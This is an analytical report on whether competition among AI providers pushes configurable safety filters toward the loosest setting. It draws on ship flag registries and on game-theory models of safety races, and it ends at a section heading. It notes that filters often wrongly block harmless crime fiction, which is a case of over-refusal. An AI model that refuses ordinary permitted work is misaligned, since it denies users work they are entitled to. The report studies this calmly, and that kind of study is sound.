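# Whether competition among AI providers pushes configurable safeguards toward the most permissive setting

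## What safety settings and ship flags have in common

Configurable safeguards are protections against harmful AI output that a customer can tighten, loosen or switch off. Providers are companies that sell businesses, governments and developers access to AI models for building their own products. A homework helper for ten-year-olds and a research tool for war-crimes lawyers cannot sensibly share one filter, so providers make some protections adjustable while keeping others fixed.

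Several providers sell broadly similar models, and a customer who finds one too strict can switch to another. This could lead to a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their standards to win or keep business until all are at or near the lowest. Shipping has faced the same possibility for much longer. An owner can register a ship under almost any country's flag, which determines whose law governs the ship, and registries compete for the business. We have decades of records on what happened to ships under this arrangement, but only a few years of records on AI settings. How much we can learn about AI from shipping depends on how closely the two arrangements match.

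### The layers of protection in an AI service

Suppose a small company sells a crime-fiction app that sends each user's premise to a provider's model, which writes the scene. A user asks for a chapter in which a poisoner explains to an accomplice what she put in the tea, and gets an error message. The company wants the chapter to go through, but its options depend on which layer of protection blocked the request.

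One layer of safeguards is built into the model during training, when the developer teaches it to refuse certain requests. A customer cannot remove this training from a model that runs on the provider's computers, but can shift the model's behavior slightly with standing instructions, such as an explanation that it is writing for adult readers of detective novels. Open-weight models are the exception. Anyone can download their parameters and run them without the provider, and a determined customer can retrain such a model until it stops refusing.

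Filters are separate programs that check the user's prompt on its way in and the model's reply on its way out. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for developers building on its Gemini models, describes a filter that rates the probability that a text belongs to a category of harm and the severity of that harm, each from negligible to high. The customer chooses the rating at which blocking starts for each category. Google has no "violence" category. The poisoning scene would most likely fall under "dangerous content", which includes instructions for harmful acts, and a chapter full of threats might trip the harassment filter instead. The crime-fiction company can raise the threshold so that the filter blocks only texts with a high rating, or turn the filter off.

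Customers who turn off a provider's blocking may still screen content themselves. Google offers a setting that blocks nothing but still returns the safety ratings, and recommends it to customers who run their own moderation. Counting the customers on the loosest settings would therefore overstate how many products go out unscreened.

Other filters are fixed, and no customer can switch them off. Google's fixed filters cover child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Google also blocks replies that risk exposing sensitive personal data such as bank account numbers. If the poisoner's recipe read like a working guide to a chemical weapon, no setting would let it through.

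Customers are also bound by usage terms, the contract that lists what they may and may not do with the model. Google reminds developers who loosen the filters that its Prohibited Use Policy still applies. A company can therefore switch off a filter as the settings allow and still breach its contract with the output. Account monitoring, which customers can't turn off, helps enforce the terms. The provider looks for patterns across many requests, such as a hundred self-described novelists asking for the same synthesis route, and can restrict or close an account.

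The crime-fiction company, then, can adjust a filter and rewrite its instructions. If the chapter still fails, the remaining option is another provider.

### What a flag state does, and why owners pick one

Every merchant ship must have a country of registration, its flag state, according to *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026), a British government release. The flag state's duties come from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body where states agree shipping rules, notes that the convention lets each state set its own conditions for granting its nationality to ships and requires it to exercise effective control over the ships that fly its flag, in administrative, technical and social matters. In practice, the flag state ensures that the hull and equipment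 are surveyed, that the officers hold valid certificates and that the crew work under lawful conditions. It often delegates the surveys to classification societies, private firms that specialise in inspecting ships.

The convention also requires a "genuine link" between ship and state. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, which deals with flags because of fishing vessels, notes that neither international law nor practice has defined the phrase. According to IMO, no binding international rules govern the registration process either. Some countries run closed registries, which take only ships tied to the country by ownership or crew. Others run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. Critics, above all the seafarers' and dockers' unions in the International Transport Workers' Federation, call the flags of open registries "flags of convenience".

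The obvious reason to choose an open registry is to save money. Open registries typically charge fees based on a ship's tonnage and don't tax a foreign owner's profits. They also let owners recruit sailors from anywhere, while an owner whose home flag requires home-country sailors has to pay home-country wages. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Request for Comments Concerning Order of Investigation* (2025), a submission from the shipowners' global trade association to a United States regulator, attributes the rapid growth of open registries in the 1980s to such crew restrictions, most of which rich countries have since dropped.

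A shipowner can avoid some repairs and lost days by choosing a flag state that seldom inspects. But under a system called port state control, the countries whose ports the ship enters can also inspect it, and they can detain it until the owner fixes any serious defects. The International Chamber of Shipping maintains that this makes reputation the main reason for choosing a flag, ahead of cost. Ports inspect ships from badly rated flags more often and more thoroughly, a detained ship loses money every day, charterers read the published defect records, and insurers may raise their premiums. The association wrote this while defending open registries against an official inquiry, so it had a strong incentive to emphasize reputation over fees. The mechanism is still plausible, because even owners who don't care about safety want to avoid delays. The strength of the effect will depend on where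 a ship trades, since a vessel that avoids strict ports avoids most of the penalty.

Much of the world fleet is now registered in open registries. *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026) cites United Nations figures showing 115,655 ships at the start of 2026, with a total capacity of 2.53 billion deadweight tons (a measure of how much a ship can carry). *Maritime and other transport*, a statistics page from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists 447 million tons under the flag of Liberia, 350 million under Panama's and 318 million under that of the Marshall Islands. These three small countries together account for about 44% of the total, compared with 0.4% for the British flag.

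Broader counts give higher shares, and they differ because there is no agreed list of open registries. The German shipping institute ISL adds up the ten largest in *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. The International Chamber of Shipping reaches 60% with only six because it includes Singapore, but it left Singapore out when it named the largest open registers in January 2026, as MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) shows. A more reliable measure is the share of the fleet that flies a flag foreign to its owner, since this doesn't depend on which registries count as open. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) puts that share at 70% of capacity at the start of 2025. For Greek owners, who have the largest fleet of any country, it was 88%.

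### How the parts correspond

| Shipping | AI services | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Provider | Well. Both earn money from those who operate under their rules. |
| Shipowner | Customer | Well, although a customer can use several providers at once. |
| Flag of the owner's home country | Default, the setting that applies when the customer chooses nothing | Poorly. An owner has to pick a flag; a default needs no decision. |
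| Safety treaties agreed at the IMO | Fixed protections | In part. States negotiate the treaties together; each provider draws up its own list. |
| Port that can inspect and detain | Market access: app stores, corporate buyers, national regulators | Poorly. Ships must dock somewhere, while an AI product has no single gate to pass. |
| Crew and coast after a wreck | People harmed by an output | In part. A wreck is visible and has a known owner; a harmful text may never be traced. |

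Customers can switch AI providers more easily than ships can switch flags. Article 92 of the law of the sea convention (as published by the Philippine maritime institute IMOA) forbids a ship to change its flag during a voyage or in a port of call, unless it has really changed owner or registry. A ship that uses two flags as it suits can be treated as a ship without nationality. No such rule binds the crime-fiction company, which could send its romance subplots to one provider and its murder scenes to another, even within the same chapter. If ease of switching were all that mattered, pressure on standards should be stronger among AI providers than among registries. But changing models can mean rewriting instructions and retesting the product, and the work this takes varies greatly between customers.

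Ports are the more serious mismatch. A port authority can act against a bad ship without the consent of its flag state, and ships of every flag have to call at some port. Where ports enforce a minimum standard, no competitor can fall below it and still reach the market. An AI provider, by contrast, writes its own list of fixed protections and can shorten it, within whatever limits national law sets.

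The two cases are also alike in that the customer who chooses the flag or setting bears the whole burden of a strict choice but only a share of the harm from a loose one. A shipowner under a strict flag pays for the repairs, the better-trained crew and the days lost to surveys. If a neglected ship sinks, the owner loses a vessel that is usually insured, while sailors may drown and oil may reach a coast whose inhabitants had no say in the flag. Liability rules that require ships to carry insurance return part of the cost of that harm to the industry. A strict filter likewise leaves the crime-fiction company with failed chapters and cancelled subscriptions. If the company loosens the filter and a usable poison recipe gets out, the person at risk may never have heard of the app, while the company and its provider face bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit.

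A corroded hull is dangerous whoever owns it, but most of the fictional murder scenes that filters block would have hurt nobody. A customer that loosens a filter that kept misclassifying fiction as instructions may be correcting an error without reducing safety. Evidence that settings have become looser therefore doesn't by itself show that more harm gets through.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

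The worry about a race to the bottom combines three claims: that defaults become looser, that the loosest available setting becomes looser, and that customers move to the provider with the loosest safeguards. Any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Defaults matter because they apply to every product whose developer never changed the settings. Dated copies of providers' documentation can show whether defaults have become looser or tighter. If a provider kept or tightened its default while rivals multiplied and loosened theirs, that would count against the claim. A looser default may not mean weaker protection, because a provider might switch a filter off by default once its newer models handle the same requests well without it. Sending identical requests to the old and new services would show whether the new one produces more harmful material. The comparison with shipping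 helps little here, since shipping has no real equivalent of a default.

The loosest available setting is the loosest one a provider permits, whether or not anyone uses it. It would be evidence against a decline if a provider withdrew a permissive option, limited it to vetted customers, or moved a category from the adjustable list to the fixed one. A filter that can already be turned off can't be loosened further, so the change to track there is whether the list of fixed protections shrinks or grows.

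The claim that customers move to the loosest provider would be weaker if strict providers kept or gained business while looser ones of similar price and quality were available, or if customers who were free to turn off their filters left them on. Ship registration offers a case that fits the claim badly. *Big Three*, Hogue's 2026 article in the trade magazine *The Maritime Executive*, recounts how Chinese authorities sharply increased detentions of Panamanian ships after a Panamanian court cancelled a Hong Kong company's port concession in January. Owners left the registry in record numbers, and it lost about 5% of its tonnage. They left to avoid detentions rather than to find weaker rules. The detentions cannot explain Panama's whole decline, because the registry had already shrunk from 371 to 350 million deadweight tons during 2025, according to UNCTAD's figures and those in its 2025 review.

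Averages can also hide the customers who matter most. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, describes a period in which Panama expelled ships linked to sanctions evasion, set age limits and saw its fleet shrink by 1.9%. How this bears on the claim depends on where the expelled ships went. UNCTAD notes that some minor flags have grown quickly, reportedly by taking this kind of business. Most owners may stay with well-regarded registries while the worst few move to the laxest flag, and those few could do much of the damage. AI customers could split the same way, so market shares alone are not enough to test the claim.

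None of the three claims is about cause. A provider may loosen a filter because customers complained about false alarms, not because of a rival. Evidence for blaming competition would be a competitor's looser setting, or a customer's threat to leave, that came before the change. Competition can also loosen settings without customers actually leaving, because a provider that expects to lose them may loosen its settings in advance. Market shares would then hardly change.

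## Economic models of competition over standards

Whether competition leads a provider to loosen its safeguards depends on how many customers a looser setting attracts, how many it drives away, and how much it costs the provider. A hypothetical example with round numbers illustrates this.

### Two providers and a hundred customers

Providers A and B sell similar models at the same price. Each has 50 customers, and each customer brings in 1 a year. Each provider picks one setting, strict or loose, for all its customers. If both are strict, each earns 50.

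Suppose A loosens its safeguards and B does not. A wins 15 of B's customers, who were tired of blocked requests, and loses m of its own who want stricter settings, such as a schoolbook publisher. A also pays 5 in liability for harm caused by its looser model. A therefore earns 50 + 15 − m − 5 = 60 − m, while B earns 35 + m. If both loosen, no customer has a reason to switch, and each provider earns 50 − 5 = 45.

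| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | A 50, B 50 | A 35 + m, B 60 − m |
| **A loose** | A 60 − m, B 35 + m | A 45, B 45 |

If B is strict, A earns 60 − m by loosening and 50 by staying strict, so A does better by loosening when m is below 10. If B is already loose, A earns 45 by loosening and 35 + m by staying strict, so the threshold is again 10. A's best choice therefore doesn't depend on B's, and B faces the same payoffs. When m is below 10, both loosen and earn 45 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had stayed strict. When m is above 10, both stay strict, even if neither cares about safety and no regulator is watching.

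In this model, competition protects the standard if enough customers will leave over a loose setting, and otherwise it produces a race to the bottom. The size of m in real markets has to be estimated from evidence, including the laboratory race games and market-share estimates discussed later.

A regulator can make strictness more profitable even when m is 0, meaning that no customer leaves in search of stricter settings. Suppose it catches a loose provider with probability d and fines it F, so that a loose provider expects to pay dF. A provider that loosens alone then expects to earn 60 − dF, against 50 if it stays strict. If its rival is already loose, it expects 45 − dF from loosening and 35 from staying strict. In both cases, strictness earns more only if dF exceeds 15 − 5, which is 10. A regulator that catches one loose provider in ten therefore needs a fine above 100, twice what a strict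 provider earns in a year. If it catches half of them, a fine just above 20 is enough. In shipping, port inspections raise d, and detaining a ship serves as the penalty F.

### Harm that neither provider pays for

Suppose each loose provider also causes 40 a year in uncompensated harm to people who are neither its customers nor its users. Economists call such harm an externality. If both providers are strict, their profits total 100. If both are loose, their profits total 90 and outsiders lose 80, which leaves 10 before counting what customers gain from looser settings.

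The table leaves out the 40 in harm to outsiders. A still compares 60 − m with 50, so the tipping point stays at m = 10 whether that harm is 0 or 4,000. Providers can therefore be too loose or too strict. At m = 8 both loosen however great the harm, while at m = 12 both stay strict even if the loose setting would hurt nobody. Only the 5 in liability makes the provider's choice depend on the damage. If the provider had to pay for all the harm, its bill would rise from 5 to 45 and loosening would lose money at any m, which is the economic case for liability rules and compulsory insurance.

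### Races in which everyone shares the disaster

The formal model of an AI race to the bottom goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

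The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Let μ be the top of the range from which capabilities are drawn, so a larger μ means capability matters more relative to reducing safety. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so teams choose s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more.

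When the importance of capability (μ) and enmity between teams (e) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take full precautions, while five face a 60% chance of disaster. In this version, once teams cut corners, adding rivals always increases the danger. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams then make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took risks to catch up.

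The result depends on there being a single prize that safety precautions make harder to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hits every firm equally. Armstrong's teams therefore skimp on safety even though they would suffer the consequences. A provider whose loose filter lets a poison recipe through may suffer very little, so it lacks even that restraint. But competition in a market for adjustable filters is ongoing, and a provider that loosens first doesn't win every customer for good. The model also has no customers who could punish a careless team by leaving, so it has no equivalent of m.

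Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a "hazard externality" in which each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, even when a disaster would harm them all. In Gan's illustrative case, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of computing power spent on research would stretch this to 69 months. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. The 18 months is an assumption borrowed from a published scenario, so the estimated gap is only as reliable as that scenario. Gan's coordinated pace is also the best one for the labs, not for society, because the calculation omits losses to outsiders and benefits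 to customers.

### Whether rivals can see each other's choices

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once, but providers can revise their settings every month and respond to one another, which makes restraint possible even when no customer demands it. Consider the two invented providers again, with m at 0 and no fine. Each stays strict as long as the other does, and loosens permanently once it sees the other loosen. Suppose each values profit in any year at three quarters of the same profit a year earlier.

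If A loosens and B notices within a year, A gains 10 in the first year and then earns 45 instead of 50 in every later year. The later losses are worth 15 today, which is more than the gain, so A stays strict. If B takes two years to notice and everything else stays the same, A gains 10 twice, which is worth 17.5 today. The losses start a year later and are worth only 11.25 today, so A loosens.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) develops a much richer version of this. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from zero to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a steady speed between those limits. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves,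 which in the simplest case means advancing together no faster than safety research.

The outcome depends on the risk of disaster, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize as a single number, the effective hazard. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, pacing cannot last, because the firms value the growth they give up more than the reduction in danger. If it is above 1, racing is no longer stable, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

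Between 0.5 and 1, the same two firms facing the same risk may end up either racing or pacing. Both would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one case with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once, and this small difference is enough to keep the race going.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. If the risk is high enough, pacing survives however long the delay before deployment. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short, and when the risk is too low, it fails whatever the delay.

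Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information makes a race more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity and μ at 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows its own, and 42% when each knows both. The models differ in what a firm can do with the information. If teams choose only once, a leader that learns its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners, whereas if firms can respond to each other, seeing a rival's move lets them retaliate.

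Providers are closer to the second situation when they change published settings, since rivals can read a new default in the documentation the day it appears. They can more easily hide changes in how strictly they enforce their usage terms or how they train models to refuse. If secrecy weakens restraint, enforcement and refusal training should loosen before the published settings do.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also hold back only if a disaster would destroy their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh leave losses to society out of the payoffs and note that firms that counted these losses would find pacing easier to sustain. When the harm falls almost entirely on outsiders, the firms themselves face almost no hazard, and the model predicts racing.

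### Who in the supply chain pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) focuses on the businesses that build products on a provider's AI model, which race models leave out. A single provider serves several competing firms. It decides how much safety training to give its model, and then each firm bargains over its fee, adds its own safety training and chooses how much to produce. Only the firms bear the losses from accidents. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots may damage their reputations by giving bad legal advice about cancelled bookings.

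Competition makes these firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes bookings from its rivals, which adds to its own profit but gives the industry no extra bookings. In Tsoy's formulas, a firm's incentive to cut accident costs is (2 + γ(N − 2))/(2 − γ) times the industry's, where N is the number of firms and γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five firms and γ at one half, the ratio is about 2.3.

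Industry profit is a lenient standard, though. If consumers' gains from cheaper products also count, the same five firms' incentive is about 7% too weak. Adding competitors does not always help, because the safety level firms aim for falls as their number grows. Each firm sells less and so has less to gain from avoiding accidents.

The provider may invest too little in safety training, because the training helps every firm but the provider recovers only part of the benefit, through fees it negotiates with each firm separately. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions and captures half the gains, and the usefulness of its safety data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider then uses a quarter of the data that would maximize joint profit, as long as the firms still add training of their own. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more,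 but no single negotiation produces that payment.

All of this depends on accidents costing the firms money. If a firm has no avoidable accident costs, it aims for a safety level of zero. A travel agency has a reason to stop its chatbot misquoting refund terms, but the crime-fiction company has little reason to worry about a poison recipe that the victim will never trace to the app.

Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. That is a large omission for configurable safeguards, since the crime-fiction company wants a looser filter mainly because its chapters get blocked. Tsoy's economic model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risk. Its main version has only one provider, so customers cannot leave for a more permissive one.

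An appendix sketches a market with several providers. In that market, competition lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment, as long as something makes it hard to switch providers. If switching is easy, providers compete away their profits and leave the market until one remains. A firm that builds on an open-weight model generally ends up with less safety overall, because it loses the provider's contribution.

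Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study how a minimum standard affects a similar chain. A generalist builds a model and raises its safety from zero, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can raise its safety further. In their simplest case, each company spends the square of the safety it adds, and revenue equals the final safety level. If they split revenue evenly, each adds 0.25, so safety reaches 0.5. Each then receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

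Now a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it already reaches. The generalist can now do nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 0.49, at a cost of 0.2401. The specialist's half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The generalist's income rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

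A drop of 0.01 is small, but lower floors can cause larger drops. The generalist prefers to do nothing whenever half the floor exceeds 0.1875, so any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the floor. A floor of 0.4 would put safety a fifth below the level the market supplied without one. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both sides receive a share of revenue, some weak floor on the specialist backfires.

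Floors on both players work much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles to 1 and each player earns 0.25, more than with no rule. Neither would do this without a rule, because each would gain by cutting back once the other had invested. The two hypothetical providers who each earn 45 when they could have earned 50 are in the same position and would also profit from a rule that bound them both.

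In Tsoy's model, a floor on the downstream firms never backfires by reducing the provider's investment, although a very strict one may lead firms to give up the provider's AI model. Tsoy attributes the difference to the quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its lack of a direct account of downstream competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Laufer's generalist agrees on its share of revenue before it invests, so it earns nothing extra by saving the specialist money. Tsoy's provider invests first and bargains afterwards, so it can charge for the safety work it saves its customers, and a higher floor increases the amount of work it can charge for.

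If a rule made only the customer answerable for how it sets a filter, the provider might weaken the refusals it trains into the model, unless customers pay for those refusals.

### Different standards for different needs

These models represent safety on a single scale, but customers differ in what they need. Laufer and colleagues observe that reasonable concerns about a chatbot used for medical screening might not all apply to a grammar checker. On this view, a range of standards serves customers better than a single compromise, because a schoolbook publisher can choose a strict setting and a crime-fiction company can choose a loose one.

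In another invented example, 70 of 100 customers prefer a strict setting and 30 prefer a loose one. Each customer gets a benefit of 1 from their preferred setting and 0.6 from the other. If everyone has to use the strict setting, the total benefit is 70 + (30 × 0.6) = 88. If customers can choose, the total is 100, because each of the 30 gains 0.4 by switching to the loose setting.

Suppose each loose setting also causes harm h. If the harm falls on the customer, the customer will loosen the setting only when h is below 0.4, which is when loosening does more good than harm. If the harm falls on outsiders, the customer will loosen it whatever h is, and letting customers choose makes things worse overall once h passes 0.4. Sorting therefore works well when whoever makes the choice bears the harm and understands the risk.

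AI services often fail this condition because the customer who picks the setting is a business. The people exposed to the output are the business's users, who may be children and may never learn that a setting exists, or outsiders such as the target of a poisoning. Users who dislike the result can leave, which gives the business some reason to care, but outsiders can't. The case for choice is strong for murder scenes that would hurt nobody, where h is close to zero, and weak for working instructions. Google's division between adjustable and fixed filters only roughly matches this distinction, since "dangerous content" stays adjustable even though it can hurt outsiders.

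Sorting can also stop a race partway. In the earlier example with m at 5, both providers would loosen. If A loosens first, B keeps 40 customers. If all 40 dislike loose settings enough to pay 1.20 each to avoid them, B earns 48 by staying strict, against 45 by following A, while A earns 55. Neither provider then wants to change, so the market settles with one strict and one loose. This outcome depends on B's customers being willing to pay extra.

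Configurable safeguards change this calculation because one provider can serve both groups. The two providers in the example had to choose a single setting for everyone, so loosening it meant losing m customers. A provider that keeps its strict default and adds a looser option can keep the schoolbook publisher, which can ignore the option. Only customers who object to the option's existence would leave, so m shrinks toward zero, while the provider can still win the 15 customers. Competition should therefore put the most pressure on the loosest available setting and much less on the default, so a default that stays strict would be weak evidence that the pressure is absent.

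## How open ship registries grew and how minimum rules were imposed

### From fourteen ships to half the world fleet

Shipowners changed flags to escape unwelcome rules long before open registries existed. *Open registers* (Montero Llácer, 2003) traces the practice to the sixteenth century, when British ships flew the Spanish flag to get around restrictions on trade with the West Indies. Panama made a business of registering foreign-owned ships, which it allowed from 1916, and a 1925 law removed all limits on an owner's nationality and residence. Its consuls registered ships in ports around the world, and Panama paid them according to the fees they collected.

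American owners were the first important customers. After the First World War the United States Shipping Board, a government agency, auctioned off confiscated ships and let the buyers move them to a foreign flag for routes on which American ships couldn't compete. W. L. Comyn, a manager at one of the buyers, told the *New York Herald* in October 1922 that the company chose Panama because it inspected engines and hulls less strictly and the company could hire German officers and a Chinese crew on the Japanese pay scale. Comyn called this the only way to compete. His account is very close to the race-to-the-bottom claim, because the owner responded to rivals' lower costs by picking a flag with weaker inspections and cheaper labour.

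Two large passenger liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, moved to Panama the same year. *States, Ships, and Secondary Registers* (Bemfeld, 2007) gives the usual explanation that the owners wanted to serve alcohol, which Prohibition forbade on American ships. The Shipping Board agreed to the transfer because Panama did not aim to rival the United States at sea and would make the ships available in a war. The American government thus kept its strict crew laws while helping shipowners avoid them.

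In the 1930s some shipowners registered their ships in Panama to save money and others to protect their property. The owner of a Greek ship could cut its crew from 62 to 22 by moving it to Panama's register, according to Montero Llácer, while Basque owners moved ships there during the Spanish Civil War so that the authorities in Bilbao could not confiscate them. The register grew from 14 ships in 1924 to 159 in 1939, which was still only about 1% of world tonnage.

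Edward Stettinius, a former American secretary of state, set up Liberia's ship register, which opened in 1948, after American owners asked for an alternative to Panama's. Panama was politically unstable, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, was investigating its ships. Crews were also much cheaper under foreign flags than under the American one. In one example published in 1962, a crew for a medium-sized tanker cost $1,200 a day under the American flag and $280 under a foreign one. Liberia overtook Panama in tonnage in 1955. By 1967 it had also passed the United Kingdom to become the largest register in the world, according to *Open Registers* (2010), a commentary in the journal *Maritime Affairs*.

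The table shows the growth in the open registries' share of the world fleet. The 1950 figure comes from The Geography of Transport Systems' *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020*, those for 1970 to 1981 from UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport, 1981* (1984), those for 1991 and 2001 from inforMARE's *Size and Composition of The Merchant Fleet*, and the last from ISL. These sources use different lists of open registries and different measures of size, so the overall trend is more reliable than the change from any one figure to the next.

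| Year | Share of world fleet | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5% | Tonnage, type not stated |
| 1970 | 22% | Deadweight |
| 1980 | 31% | Deadweight |
| 1981 | 29% | Deadweight, with Singapore no longer counted as open |
| 1991 | 35% | Gross tonnage (ships' enclosed volume) |
| 2001 | 54% | Gross tonnage |
| 2025 | 55% | Deadweight, ten largest open registries only |

Most of the dip in 1981 came from a reclassification. Singapore had announced rules that would in effect close its register, so UNCTAD moved it to another category. The Geography of Transport Systems gives a much higher share, 72% for 2021, probably because it counts any ship whose owner chose a foreign flag.

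According to inforMARE, the countries of the European Union held 30% of world gross tonnage in 1980 and 12% in 2001. Open registries gained only part of the share they lost. SNF, a Norwegian research institute, found that the emerging maritime nations of Asia raised their share from under 3.5% in 1970 to almost 15% in 1987. It links the growth of both the Asian fleets and the open registries to the shipping crisis of those years, when there were too many ships and owners were desperate to cut costs.

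These figures show owners moving to cheaper flags, but not necessarily to the most lenient ones. When Liberia and Panama changed places as the largest registry, the cause was usually politics more than standards. Liberia's register shrank after a military coup in 1980. In October 1989 the White House announced that it would ban Panamanian ships from American ports from the following February. The United States invaded Panama in December and never applied the ban, yet by April 1990 Panama's register had lost 9 million gross tons, almost a fifth of its fleet. Most of that tonnage went to Liberia, which, like the Bahamas, had cut its fees. Registries did compete on price, but low fees could not make up for the risk of losing access to major ports.

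### Second registers in the traditional maritime states

Traditional maritime states responded by opening their own registers with looser crew rules. Erling Dekke Næss, a shipowner living in the tax haven of Bermuda, proposed Norway's international register in 1984, when Norwegian companies were selling ships abroad or moving them to cheaper flags. The proposal met with little enthusiasm at first, but Norway opened the register in 1987. In Norway's case, the looser foreign rules and the departures came before the change, which points to competition as the cause.

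Bemfeld sets out the rules of several such registers, which existed alongside the national ones.

| Second register | Opened | Nationality rule for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| France (Kerguelen Islands) | 1986 | A quarter French at first |
| Norway | 1987 | Only the master had to be Norwegian |
| Denmark | 1988 | Only the master had to be Danish, until 2004 |
| Germany | 1989 | At least five German seafarers on ships above 8,000 gross tons |
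| Portugal (Madeira) | 1989 | Half, including the master, from European or Portuguese-speaking countries; the register could waive this |

The savings came from wages and taxes. Norway's second register lets owners pay foreign sailors at their home countries' rates under collective agreements, as Skipsrevyen's *Bergens stolthet* explains. Germany has a similar rule, and Denmark exempted seafarers' pay from tax. Safety rules changed much less. Ships on the Danish, German and Norwegian second registers remained under the same national laws and safety treaties as ships on the main registers. France loosened labour rules further. When it set the terms for the Kerguelen register, it left out about half of the ILO conventions it had ratified.

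These states kept their strict registers and added a looser option, as an AI provider can with its filters. Norway loosened its rules for international routes, where foreign competition was strongest, but ships on its second register may not carry cargo or passengers between Norwegian ports.

The policy kept some ships under European flags. Germany's fleet stopped shrinking when its second register opened, and Europe's three largest registers are now Madeira, the Danish international register and the Isle of Man, according to ISL. But European owners control about 36% of the world fleet, and only 16% of it flies a European flag.

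### Attempts to tie a ship to its flag

The most direct way to end the competition would have been to stop owners from registering ships in countries they had no connection to. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. Under an earlier draft, other countries had to recognise a ship's nationality only if that link existed, which would have given them a way to punish sham registrations, but the final text dropped this condition. IMO cites a 1999 ruling by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively. On that reading, another country cannot refuse to recognise a flag merely because the owner lives elsewhere.

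European governments also tried to keep the open registries out of rule-making. In 1959 they used their majority in the new IMO to deny Liberia and Panama seats on its safety committee, even though the IMO's founding treaty reserved most of those seats for the largest ship-owning nations. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960 that this breached the treaty. The open registries therefore helped write the safety rules their ships would later have to follow.

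Developing countries made the next attempt in the 1970s through UNCTAD. Their main concern was who owned the world's ships. According to an account published by the legal information service i-law, UNCTAD's secretariat argued that rich countries kept control of shipping by combining flags of convenience with labour from poor countries. If a ship had to have an economic link with its flag state, owners might have to invest in the countries that supplied the crews. Rich countries, where most owners lived, resisted such a requirement until 1985.

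The resulting 1986 UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships covered ownership, management and crews, but its negotiators rejected the phrase "economic genuine link". It needed 40 member states with at least a quarter of world tonnage to take effect. By March 2020 only 15 had joined, according to IMO. Liberia was one of them, which suggests the final text posed little threat to open registries. Most other governments had little reason to join. A state with an open registry would have accepted limits on its business that did not apply to its rivals, and a state whose shipowners used foreign flags would have raised those owners' costs.

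### Safety treaties and the ships of non-members

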